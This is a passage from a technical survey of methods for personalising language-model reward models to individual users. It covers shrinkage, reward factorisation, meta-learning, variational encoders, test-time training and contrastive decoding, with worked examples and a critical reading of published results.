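Statisticians call this shrinkage towards the population. A user with no history gets the baseline, and one with a long history gets roughly what their own choices imply. Some such limit is necessary, as the last row shows. If the user picks the longer answer every time, the unpenalised fit keeps improving as δ falls, so no value of δ is best.

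The penalty δ²/2 is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any choices, that users' deviations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Shrinkage is sensible under that assumption because eight choices can misrepresent a user's taste. Someone with exactly average taste would pick the longer answer at least six times out of eight about 1% of the time. But shrinkage makes the estimates worse for people whose tastes really are unusual. After four comparisons, a user who prefers longer answers three times out of four still gets a model close to indifferent.

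Shrinkage acts much like the contrast weight λ, but it weakens as the number of comparisons grows. In the table it multiplies the unpenalised deviation by 0.47 after four comparisons, 0.63 after eight and 0.94 after 80. Applying a λ below 1 to a deviation that the fit has already shrunk shrinks it a second time.

The value that the weight is shrunk towards also matters. Penalizing the user's whole weight would pull it towards zero, which means indifference, and would give −0.68 after eight comparisons. That is closer to this user's choices than −0.39, but every new user would start at zero, so the model would not use what it had learned about people in general.

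RBD's penalty responds to more data differently from the penalty in the example. The loss is an average over all comparisons, so multiplying the objective by |D| gives each user a penalty of ρ_dev times the average number of comparisons per user times ‖Vd_u‖². If every user supplies ten times as much data, the penalty also grows tenfold, and a typical user's deviation is shrunk as much as before unless developers retune ρ_dev. Only users with more data than average have their deviations shrunk less.

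### How many raters, and how different

As tested, LoRe and RBD can find only tastes that the frozen reward model already encodes. Barreto and colleagues train the encoding as well. Their reward-features model replaces the last layer of a 2-billion-weight language model with d outputs, called reward features, and gives each rater d positive or negative weights. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for it. Training adjusts the whole network along with the raters' weights. The features then stay fixed, and adapting to a new user is ordinary logistic regression, which is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The model needs enough features to express people's differences, but with too many it becomes a separate reward model for each rater and learns nothing shared that it can apply to new users.

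To test the model, Barreto and colleagues relabelled about 61,000 comparisons using simulated raters, who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They then adapted the model to 500 simulated users who were not in the training data. With 32 features and ten comparisons per user, it predicted about 70% of choices.

Refitting the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to the same ten comparisons did no better than leaving it unchanged. Barreto and colleagues take this as evidence that features learned without information about who made each choice fail to capture differences in taste. They may be right, but the pooled model's last layer also has far more than 32 weights, and ten comparisons are very little data for fitting that many.

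The first section described their bound on the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss over the whole population. For a fixed model and m raters who each make n comparisons, that gap is, with a probability of at least 95%, at most

(1 / 3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], where g = log 40 ≈ 3.69.

The loss here is capped and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A is the variance of the loss across one user's comparisons, averaged over users, and B is the variance between users in their average loss. More comparisons per rater reduce only the part that contains A. With illustrative values of A = 0.04 and B = 0.01, the bound works out as follows:

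| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.042 |

Spreading 10,000 comparisons over 1,000 people instead of 100 cuts the bound by almost three-quarters. A second bound, for a model chosen by fitting, adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models under consideration. Letting the model distinguish users increases that number, which raises the second bound modestly.

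The shared part matters most for small groups. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) study LoRe's model with groups in place of individuals. When each group has a separate reward model, the error bound depends on how many comparisons that group supplied, so a small minority gets a poor model. When the groups share the directions V, the bound they prove shrinks as the whole dataset grows. The benefit comes from V, which everyone's data help to estimate, while each group's weights must still be estimated from its own choices.

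More data from more people still won't reveal a direction that none of them cares about. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* makes this idea precise for a fixed set of users whose true rewards are features φ(x, y) multiplied by personal weights w_u. A system shows a user several responses, observes the choice, refits its model and repeats. Its regret is the reward that a user loses when the model's top-ranked response is not the user's favourite. The paper makes two main assumptions:

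- The possible models form a closed and bounded set, and rewards vary continuously within it.
- For practically every prompt, each user's favourite response beats the next best by at least some fixed margin.

Suppose the system has the users' weights right but its features are wrong by g. User u's reward is then wrong by w_u · g, and the average squared error over users is gᵀGg, where G is the average of w_u w_uᵀ. If gᵀGg is zero, nobody's choices can reveal the mistake. The paper's condition, decision-relevant user diversity, applies to all wrong models whose weights are close to the truth but whose recommendations are worse for users than the true model's. It requires gᵀGg to stay above some fixed positive number for all of these models, however close their weights get to the truth.

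A simpler sufficient condition is that the users' weights span all K directions. If there are two directions and every user has weights (1, 1), an error of g = (1, −1) cancels out for all of them. A single user with weights (1, −1) would reveal the error, because that user's reward would be wrong by 2. The condition applies to total weights, so "diversity" is a slightly misleading name. With one direction, a population in which everyone has a weight of 0.85 meets the condition even though its users don't differ.

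By the theorem, diversity is enough for a simple learner that refits after every choice to keep its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Without diversity, regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as log T for every learner in a broad class. For data collected in advance, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret below ε grows only as log(1/ε).

The half of the theorem about missing diversity seems never to apply under the paper's assumptions. Diversity fails only if there are wrong models that incur regret even though their rewards come arbitrarily close to the true ones for essentially every user. But once the two sets of rewards are closer than half the margin, the same response has the highest reward under both, and the regret is zero. The two assumptions therefore appear to guarantee diversity by themselves. The result for data collected in advance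 also suggests this, since its statement requires the two assumptions and doesn't mention diversity.

On this reading, diversity affects how long learning takes. The upper bound on total regret grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest difference in loss between the true model and a wrong one that causes regret, and that difference is small when few users care about a direction. The margin is also a strong assumption for text, because changing one word seldom changes how much someone likes an answer. The paper suggests treating imperceptibly different responses as the same.

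In an online simulation with ten users and ten directions, regret levelled off within the first 200,000 of 400,000 rounds, which fits the favourable half of the theorem. The simulation did not test a population that lacked diversity. The theorem also doesn't cover users who were not in the training data, the case that matters most for personalisation. If such a user cares about something that no rater's choices revealed, no setting of the K weights can express it.

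### Starting from a frozen population score

In the worked example, the population weight stayed at 0.85 while the user's deviation changed. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, use this approach to predict which of two research proposals a scientist would prefer. A language model first scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. If x is the difference between the two proposals' scores, the probability that researcher u prefers proposal A to proposal B is

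σ(b(A, B) + d_u · x).

The population score b(A, B) is positive if people in general would favour A. It enters the logistic regression as an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at one, so the fit adjusts only the six personal weights in d_u. A prior centred on zero shrinks these weights, as the penalty did in the example.

RBD's users jointly determine the baseline, whereas here it is fixed in advance and researchers' choices can't change it. The baseline can also take any form. For example, Fan and colleagues' includes rules that apply only when a proposal meets some condition. However, mistakes in the baseline look like personal taste. If b undervalues novelty, every researcher gets a similar positive deviation for novelty. This is a real risk here because the training labels for b were the majority votes of three language models that had access to information about how the research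 was later received. The deviations therefore measure how a researcher differs from that panel, which may not represent other scientists.

Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals for fitting and ten for testing. Fan and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if it held with the proposals in either order, and weighted it by the researcher's confidence. The population score alone scored 0.680, and adding the personal weights gave 0.679. A final version also gave each researcher personal rules, such as a bonus that applies only to certain proposals. It accepted a rule only if, in leave-one-out tests on the 15 comparisons, the rule corrected at least one prediction and made none wrong that had been right. This version scored 0.693, but with 70 test comparisons in all, the improvement amounts to about one comparison.

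The personal weights helped more with 50 simulated researchers based on real publication records, raising the score from 0.537 to 0.573. For the real researchers, the choice of baseline mattered far more than the personal weights. When Fan and colleagues kept the personal fitting the same but substituted three other baselines, the scores ranged from 0.583 to 0.667, all below what the original baseline scored with no personal data.

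Some tastes seem to depend on context in ways that no fixed set of weights can capture. The best example is two researchers who judged the same ten test pairs and disagreed about five, so a shared score could not be right for both of them on those five. The personal weights predicted both researchers' choices correctly on one of the five, and the version with rules did so on three. For one researcher, the number of correct predictions across all ten pairs rose from four with the population score to eight with the rules, while for the other it fell from seven to six.

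## Adapting to a new user with few answers

After developers have fitted the shared part of a reward model, they still need weights for people who were not in the training data. The methods for finding these weights all freeze most of the network, but they differ in what they store for each user, how many comparisons the user has to make, and how much computation they need. The user's patience is usually the tightest limit. If someone needs half a minute to read two responses and pick one, fifteen comparisons take seven or eight minutes, while a computer can fit a handful of weights to the answers in about a tenth of a second.

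### Solving for a few coefficients

PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, stores six to eight weights per user, one for each shared reward function. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters computes these functions.

PReF multiplies the functions by the weights, which makes training both at once unstable. To get starting values, its developers put the training choices in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and split it into two smaller tables using singular value decomposition. This works only if many users judge the same pairs. PRISM has one annotator per prompt, so the developers had a language model play 50 of PRISM's participants on each pair, which gave about 110,000 simulated choices.

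Adding a new user doesn't change the network. Logistic regression fits the user's weights, with a penalty that pulls them towards zero rather than towards the population's weights.

PReF saves comparisons by choosing each question in light of the earlier answers. Let f be the difference between two responses' scores on the shared functions. The uncertainty about that pair is

√(fᵀH⁻¹f), where H = ρI + Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s) f_s f_sᵀ.

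The sum runs over the questions the user has already answered, p_s is the probability of one of the two choices in question s under the current weights, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. Each past question makes H larger in the direction it covered. The increase is greatest when the two choices were equally likely, where p_s(1 − p_s) is 0.25, and small when the answer was predictable. The next question is the pair with the highest uncertainty.

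Suppose the shared functions measure brevity and formality, and ρ is 1. A user has answered four questions, each comparing two responses that differ by one unit of brevity and are equally formal. If the predicted probability of each choice is still 50%, H is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 for brevity and 1 for formality. Another brevity question has an uncertainty of √(1/2) = 0.71 and a formality question has 1.00, so PReF chooses a formality question. The answer lowers the uncertainty for formality to √(1/1.25) = 0.89, still above 0.71, so the next question is also about formality.

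PReF's developers say it needs 10 to 20 questions to adapt to a new user. In simulation, 15 deliberately chosen questions gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as PReF. After five answers on the simulated version of PRISM, a language model playing the user preferred PReF's responses to unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time. Responses that followed instructions written by the real participants won 61.9% of the time.

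The developers also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, though their chart of individual results covers 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. For each of 30 prompts, a volunteer saw two responses and picked one or neither. PReF chose the first 15 questions and used the answers to fit the volunteer's weights. The other 15 prompts were random and were used to test the result. The volunteers did not know about the switch.

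Each test question paired a short default answer from GPT-4o with a revision of it. GPT-4o wrote many revisions with randomly chosen traits, such as formal and humorous, and the fitted reward was used to pick one for the volunteer. The shared functions came from 84 simulated users, each defined by two such traits.

The personalised response won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent judgements would give, which is consistent with the large differences between volunteers. Some chose the personalised response almost every time, and others were close to indifferent.

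This is a good result for 15 answers and functions learned from simulated users, but the study lacks an important control, a condition that picks the revision using average weights or another volunteer's weights. Some of the 67% may therefore reflect traits that most of the volunteers liked. Comparing λ = 1 with λ = 0 would isolate the effect of personalization, but the study compares a personal reward with GPT-4o's default.

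PReF also did poorly in a later comparison on PersonalLLM's simulated users, reported in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026). With the most diverse users, it predicted 94.4% of choices for people in the training data but only 81.1% for new ones. A pooled model, which ignores who the user is, did better on the new users, predicting 90.5% of their choices.

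### A gradient step from a learned starting point

Meta Reward Modeling replaces the start from zero with a start that training has tuned for quick adaptation. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use only two shared reward functions, so each user has two weights. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training user and set aside 10% of that person's comparisons for practice.
2. Begin with the shared starting weights, w₀, and take one gradient step on the practice comparisons.
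3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights on the other 90%.
4. Adjust w₀ and the shared functions to lower that loss.

Step 2 then adapts the weights to a new user using whatever comparisons are available. The reward under w₀ is the population baseline, and the change in the weights produces the personal deviation. Stopping after one update also limits the deviation, much as a penalty would.

That limit may be severe. Cai and colleagues use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. Adam's first step moves every weight up or down by the learning rate, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. If the optimiser restarts for each user, one step on two weights can give users only four different pairs of weights.

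The method also gives more influence to users whom it fits badly. In step 4, it multiplies each user's loss L by

σ((L − τ) / γ),

where τ is the median loss in the batch and γ = 0.5. Suppose a batch contains two users with losses of 0.9 and 0.5, and τ is 0.7. The factors are σ(0.4) = 0.60 and σ(−0.4) = 0.40, so the harder user's loss counts one and a half times as much. A very small γ puts nearly all the weight on the hardest users, and in the tests it lowered accuracy both overall and for the worst-served tenth. One risk is that a high loss can mean careless answers as well as unusual taste. No model can get the expected loss of someone who answers at random below log 2, about 0.69, so such a person would keep attracting extra weight.

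Cai and colleagues tested the method on real choices, with half the users left out of training. Accuracy for those new users was:

| Model | PRISM | Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training user |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older frozen model | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer frozen model | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Most of the competing methods used the older frozen model, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. It leads by 0.7 points on PRISM, and only the results with the newer model are marked as statistically significant.

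The starting point affects accuracy more than the reweighting does. On PRISM, fitting each user's weights independently cut accuracy for new users to 63.1%, worse than the pooled model, while removing the reweighting cut it to 64.5%. For the worst-served tenth of new users, reweighting raised accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9%. Both figures are below chance partly because each person has so few test comparisons that some land in the bottom tenth by bad luck.

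Adding a second shared function improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more did not help. With one function, a user's weight can only rescale the scores or reverse their order. The small gain from a second function suggests that, as with RBD, little of the method's accuracy on PRISM comes from modeling individual taste.

### An encoder that infers a user code

Developers can avoid fitting anything for a new user by training a network to turn a set of answers directly into a user code. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced this approach, known as VPL. A frozen language model converts each answered comparison into numbers. An encoder combines the comparisons into a normal distribution over a code z, with a mean and a variance for each dimension. The reward model then takes both the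 response and a code drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

E[log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z))] − β · KL(q(z | answers) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term is the usual measure of fit to the user's choices. The second penalises codes that deviate from a standard normal distribution, which carries no information about any user. This penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individual answers.

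Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They simulated two types of user, one who always prefers the more helpful response and one who always prefers the more honest response, and dropped pairs on which the two agree. Given two to eight answers from a fixed set of survey questions, a version of VPL built on the small model GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a pooled model. They also used the variance of the code to choose informative questions, which halved the number of questions needed in simulated robot tasks. They did not test this method on language.

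A fixed-size code may also stop improving as a user gives more answers. In PReF's tests on simulated users, VPL's score rose from 78% after five answers to 80% after twenty, while PReF's rose from 77% to 85%. The paper describes this measure as a win rate in one place and ranking accuracy in another.

### When the model ignores the code

VPL can train without visible problems and still become a pooled model that treats every user alike, a failure called posterior collapse. The reward model receives the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict the choices that most people share. Early in training the code is noisy, so the reward model gains little from using it. If the reward model does not use the code, training pushes the encoder to output the standard normal distribution for every user, because that reduces the KL penalty to zero.

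Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a simple way to detect a collapsed model. They take a user's comparisons, swap the chosen and rejected responses, and feed the reversed set to the encoder. The variance of the code stays the same either way, but its mean changes sign in a working model and stays the same in a collapsed one.

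Their repair, SPL, makes that behaviour part of the training. With μ for the mean and ℓ for the logarithm of the variance, it adds the penalty

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)).

The first part is zero when the two means point in opposite directions, and the second is zero when the two sets of log-variances point in the same direction. SPL then reshapes the normal distribution with a series of shifts and rescalings, so that codes can form separate clusters. The part of the encoder's output that reverses under swapping controls the shifts, and the part that stays the same controls the rescaling. SPL also gives the code more influence on the reward when the code's signal is strong.

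Kim and Kim tested VPL with four simulated types of user, and it collapsed at all three penalty strengths and both model sizes. Its accuracy was about 57%, the same as a pooled model's, while SPL reached about 62% and never collapsed. SPL added less than 2% to training time.

However, an active code may barely improve accuracy. With two types of user and a 3-billion-parameter model, 88% of VPL's code dimensions varied between users at one penalty setting, but its accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for the pooled model and 63.3% for SPL. Developers therefore need to compare accuracy with a pooled baseline as well as run the swap test.

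The mirrored user is also odd, because reversing every choice reverses even the tastes a person shares with everyone. The mirror image of someone who likes clear, accurate answers prefers muddled, false ones. Mirroring only the user's deviation from the population would make more sense for a contrastive reward.

Lee and colleagues instead combine an encoder with shared reward functions in a method called Variational Reward Factorization (VRF). VRF turns each comparison into a normal distribution and gives the more certain ones more weight. If one comparison puts a user at 1 on some dimension with a variance of 0.25, and another puts the user at −1 with a variance of 1, their weights are the inverses of the variances, 4 and 1. The combined estimate is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6, with a variance of 1/5. VRF then measures how close this combined distribution is to several shared ones, each paired with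 a reward function, and converts the distances into positive weights that add up to one. A user with few answers therefore gets a blend of patterns already found in other users.

VRF also makes less confident predictions when the reward functions give different gaps for a pair. If their weighted average gap is 1 and the variance around it is 4, VRF replaces the gap with 1 / √(1 + 4π/8) = 0.62, which lowers the predicted probability from 73% to 65%.

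VRF correctly predicted 61.6% of new users' choices on PRISM, compared with 60.2% for the pooled model and 58.8% for VPL. Its lead over the best competing method was largest, at 1.9 points, when users had supplied only one comparison. The gain depends on a training term that keeps the shared distributions apart. Without it, accuracy for new PRISM users fell to 58.2%. Calibration improved more clearly, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies falling from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

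The encoders' clearest advantage is speed. Once the language model has processed the comparisons, VRF infers a user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds and VPL infers a user's code in 0.2 milliseconds, whereas PReF, LoRe and another gradient-based method take 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million users, VRF would take ten minutes and the gradient-based methods roughly a day or more, but a single user who has just spent several minutes answering questions would not notice the difference.

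### Writing the answers into the weights

A user's past comparisons can also go straight into the prompt, with no code or fitting. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models trained to read such prompts use the labels that show which response the user chose. They reversed enough labels in the examples to reverse the correct prediction, but the models changed only 14% of the predictions they had got right before. The models evidently used the examples, since including them raised accuracy on the training data from about 50% to at least 97% in one test, but they mostly did not use the labels.

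Test-time training stores the comparisons in the network's weights instead. Wang and colleagues' version, P-TTT, modifies one weight matrix in every sixth layer. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the layer's internal descriptions of a chosen and a rejected response, and let v be a direction derived from the part of the network that computes the final score. Each comparison changes the matrix W by

W ← W + η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

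This is a gradient step, but its formula is known in advance, so it needs only a forward pass through the network. Everything else stays frozen.

In the simplified one-layer case that Wang and colleagues analyse, the user's comparisons change the reward of a new response with description k by c · Σ(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀk, where c is a positive constant and k⁺ and k⁻ describe the chosen and rejected responses in each comparison. The reward rises if the new response resembles the chosen responses more than the rejected ones, and falls if it resembles them less. Suppose the user has made only one comparison, with k⁺ = (1, 0) and k⁻ = (0, 1), and c is 0.5. Response A, at (0.8, 0.2), gains 0.30, and response B, at (0.3, 0.6), loses 0.15. If the unmodified network put B ahead by 0.20, A now leads by 0.25. Reversing the label would instead put B ahead by 0.65.

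The result has the form of a contrastive reward, with a personal deviation that changes sign if the user's choices are reversed. But training always scores responses with the modified weights, so nothing ensures that the unmodified network gives a good population baseline.

With four comparisons per user, P-TTT changed 78% of its predictions in the label-reversal test. It also had the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks, here with a 0.5-billion-weight model:

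| Method | UltraFeedback, two types | UltraFeedback, four types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| SPL | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

All these users are simulated, and both UltraFeedback tests use the same types of user as training. VPL's result also shows how much such rankings depend on the set-up. Poddar and colleagues reported 74.8% for VPL on their own two-type test, nearly identical to P-TTT's score here. The pooled models in the two studies are equally close to chance, so the difference probably comes more from the difficulty of training VPL than from limits on what a user code can represent.

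P-TTT scored a batch of 32 samples in 2.4 to 4.7 seconds, about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the comparisons in the prompt and six to ten times as fast as fine-tuning for each user. All of a user's updates to a matrix share the same v, so a service only needs to store the sum of the differences k⁺ − k⁻ for each modified layer. For the smaller of the two models tested, that is about 19,000 numbers instead of about 17 million. Alternatively, the service could keep the four comparisons and recompute the update when needed.

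### Small codes in place of private adapters

The most flexible option is a private adapter for every user. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) ask how much of such an adapter is specific to its user. They study language models adapted to people's past records, not reward models fitted to comparisons, but the storage problem is the same. Each private adapter they tested has 4.19 million weights, so storing adapters for a million users at two bytes per weight would take 8.4 terabytes.

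Different users share much of that content. Sui and colleagues found 32 directions, less than 1% of those available, that accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of the updates in other users' adapters. Directions derived from random partitions of the same size accounted for 14 to 21 percentage points less, which is still a substantial share, so some of the overlap does not depend on who the users are.

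The usefulness of a shared direction also varied between requests from the same user. These differences accounted for 83% of the variation in usefulness on a film-tagging task and 61% on a news-sorting task. A fixed set of weights per user would not capture them, as was the case for some of the quantum-computing researchers in the previous section.

LINEUP, a method from Sui and colleagues, selects from a bank of shared updates based on the user's history and mixes them based on the current request. A code of eight numbers then adjusts the model's internal states for that user. Only this code needs gradient training for a new user, but the service must also store the user's history or a summary of it. LINEUP scored best on all 12 measures across six LaMP tasks, in a comparison that included private adapters. Nobody has yet shown that eight numbers work as well for a reward model that learns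 from a dozen comparisons.

### Choosing a method

If a service can ask new users questions, the natural first option is to fit a few coefficients to each user's answers to well-chosen questions, preferably shrinking the weights towards the population's rather than towards zero. An encoder makes more sense when ratings arrive continually from millions of people. The evidence for test-time training is promising but comes only from simulated users.

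| Method | Stored per user | User data in the tests | Work for a new user | What speaks for it | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few coefficients (PReF) | 6–8 weights | 5–20 comparisons in most tests | Logistic regression, about 0.1 seconds | People preferred the resulting answers; it chooses informative questions | No control with average weights; weak on new users in one later test |
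| Gradient step from a learned start (Meta Reward Modeling) | 2 weights | About three conversations, or 50 comparisons | One gradient step on two weights | Beat a pooled model on real people's choices | Gain of under one point on PRISM with the same frozen model |
| Encoder (VPL, SPL, VRF) | A short code or a few weights | 1–9 comparisons | One forward pass, under a millisecond after processing the text | Fastest to adapt; VPL and VRF estimate their own uncertainty | The reward model may ignore the code |
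| Test-time training (P-TTT) | About 19,000 numbers, or the comparisons themselves | 4 comparisons | One forward pass through the network | Responds to which answer the user chose; most accurate in its own tests | No results from real users |
| Small code in a language model (LINEUP) | 8 numbers plus the history | Past records, no comparisons | Gradient training of the code alone | Beat private adapters with a tiny fraction of the storage | Untested as a reward model |
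| Private adapter | 4.19 million weights in the version tested | Past records, no comparisons | Fine-tuning for each user | Can express the widest range of differences | Expensive to store, and prone to overfitting when data are scarce |

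## Comparing one model with and without information about the user

The log-ratio reward needs a generic model and a personalised one. Bu and colleagues make the personalised model by tuning an adapter on each user's writing, but a prompt can replace the adapter. Developers run one frozen language model twice, with and without a description or history of the user in the prompt, and treat the difference in log-probability as the personal deviation. This requires no training, though the result depends entirely on how the user information changes the model's probabilities.

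### Steering with a sentence about the user

He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, introduced the method. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Let ℓ(t | C, x) be the logit of token t when the prompt x comes with a context C, such as "I am a toddler", and let ℓ(t | x) be its logit without the context. Context Steering replaces the usual logit with

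ℓ(t | C, x) + s · [ℓ(t | C, x) − ℓ(t | x)].

The parameter s sets the strength of the context's influence. At s = −1 the context has no effect, at s = 0 the model responds as it normally would with the context in its prompt, and positive values exaggerate the context's influence. The expression also equals ℓ(t | x) plus (1 + s) times the difference, so the contrast weight λ is 1 + s.

Suppose the model is explaining Newton's second law and can continue with either a formula or a toy car. It picks the toy car 10% of the time without the context and 60% with "I am a toddler". The log-odds of the toy car rise from −2.20 to 0.41, a difference of 2.60. With s = 1, the log-odds become −2.20 + 2 × 2.60 = 3.01, a probability of 95%. The probability is 99.97% with s = 3 and 29% with s = −0.5.

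Each token takes two forward passes instead of one. He and colleagues measured about twice as much computation as in ordinary generation.

In their user study, 15 people each rated 70 film descriptions that the model had written for fans of a randomly chosen genre. They rated the text as more personalised when s was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.67. This shows that the parameter works as intended, but the participants didn't rate how much they liked the text or choose the genre themselves. Exaggeration can also introduce errors. At the strongest setting, the model described *Blade Runner 2049* to comedy fans as having campy humour. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by up to 4.6% at s = 3, and values of 4 or more typically caused numerical problems.

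In *SteerX*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Context Steering on reviews and Reddit posts by 100 very active users. They put two of the user's past texts in the prompt and compared the output with what the user actually wrote. Compared with simply including those texts, amplifying their influence raised ROUGE-1 in three of the four combinations of task and model and lowered it in the fourth, Reddit posts with the larger model. All four changes were smaller than 0.01.

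### The reward behind the difference

Zhang and colleagues use the same difference in REAR to score whole responses, and they derive it from a claim about rewards. Their proposition supposes that the model without the user's description p writes as if it were maximising a reward r₀, and that the model with the description writes as if it were maximising another reward, r. Then there is a preference-related reward r_p such that

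r = r₀ + α · r_p,

where α is the weight that the model already gives to the description. The aim is to replace α with a weight of the developer's choosing, α̂.

The proof uses a standard result about a model that maximises its total reward plus β times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. If such a model adds token a to a text s, making the text s′, the reward for that token is

β log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

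V is the expected value from that point on. Zhang and colleagues write this equation for both runs, subtract one from the other and define r_p as the difference divided by α. When they add up the rewards of all the tokens in a response, each V(s′) cancels the next V(s), leaving only the value at the start, which is the same for every response to the prompt. With α̂ in place of α, the total reward is a constant plus β times the REAR score. This score is the log-probability without the description plus λ times the log-ratio, where the contrast weight λ equals α̂ / α.

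Ranking responses requires neither α nor β. A λ of 2 gives the description twice the weight that the model gives it unaided.

The main assumption is that each run is optimal for some reward, with the same β. Zhang and colleagues justify it by the model's extensive training, but the assumption is weak because some such reward always exists. The proposition is therefore close to a definition of r_p as whatever remains after the subtraction, and it would hold even if the model misread the description. Because r₀ includes β log π_ref, a response can score well because similar text was common in training, so r₀ is not purely a measure of quality.

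The case for REAR therefore rests on its experiments. In the main one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each prompt with the user's preference included, and the REAR score selected one. This is cheaper than running the model twice for every token, because a model can score a finished response in a single pass. Sixteen responses need 16 extra passes. A second version used the score during writing, to choose between possible continuations line by line. Most of the tests came from PrefEval, which checks whether responses respect preferences that a user revealed earlier in a conversation:

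| Test | One ordinary response | Best of 16, judged by the model itself | Best of 16 with REAR | Line-by-line search with REAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, explicit preference | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| PrefEval, implicit choice | 71.5 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| PrefEval, implicit preference | 12.0 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench (custom instructions) | 75.3 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
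| Ping-Pong (role-play) | 2.97 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.03 |

REAR clearly helps on PrefEval and makes little difference on the other two tests. Some of these figures match results in the paper's comparison of weights for settings other than the default λ = 20. At the default, best-of-16 scored 15.4 on implicit preference and 3.02 on role-play. The 3.03 for line-by-line search matches the result at λ = 1, where the score doesn't use the run without the user description, so it isn't evidence that contrasting the two runs helps. On PrefEval, the comparison of weights starts at λ = 3, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain at λ = 1.

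On mathematics problems, where an instruction about the task replaced the user's preference, the gains persisted when Zhang and colleagues reworded the instruction but disappeared when they substituted an unrelated one. The score therefore evidently responds to the meaning of the text. But it can only amplify whatever influence the text still has on the model. With five extra turns of conversation between the stated preference and the question, the ordinary response's score fell from 67.0 to 13.3 and that of line-by-line search from 77.7 to 33.4. With 100 extra turns, the scores were 4.0 and 7.2.

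### From contrasting prompts to named attributes

REAR needs a written description of what the user wants. Many people can't give one, so *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) infers it from their choices. It starts with 41 named attributes, such as concise, emotional and old-fashioned. To score a response for emotion, it computes the response's log-probability after the instruction "You are an emotional AI assistant" and subtracts its log-probability after "You are an AI assistant". For a user with 50 comparisons, a small model with one or two billion weights scores 100 responses under 42 instructions, which takes 4,200 passes and no training.

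The user's reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores. To find the weights, Drift subtracts the rejected response's scores from the chosen one's, adds up these differences over all the user's comparisons, and rescales the totals so that their squares sum to one.

Take two attributes, concise and warm. In one comparison, the chosen response has a log-probability of −40 under the plain instruction, −37 under the concise one and −41 under the warm one, so it scores 3 for concise and −1 for warm. The rejected response has −42, −43 and −40, so it scores −1 and 2. The differences are 4 and −3. With two more comparisons, the calculation is:

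| Comparison | Concise | Warm | Share of all users who make the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3 | 75% |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 90% |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 25% |
| User's total | 8 | −6 | |
| Average total over all users | 6.5 | −1.3 | |
| User's total minus the average | 1.5 | −4.7 | |

The user's totals have a length of √(8² + 6²) = 10, so the weights are 0.8 for concise and −0.6 for warm. A new response that scores 2 for concise and 3 for warm gets 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2. Another that scores 1 for concise and −1 for warm gets 1.4, so Drift predicts that the user will choose the second response.

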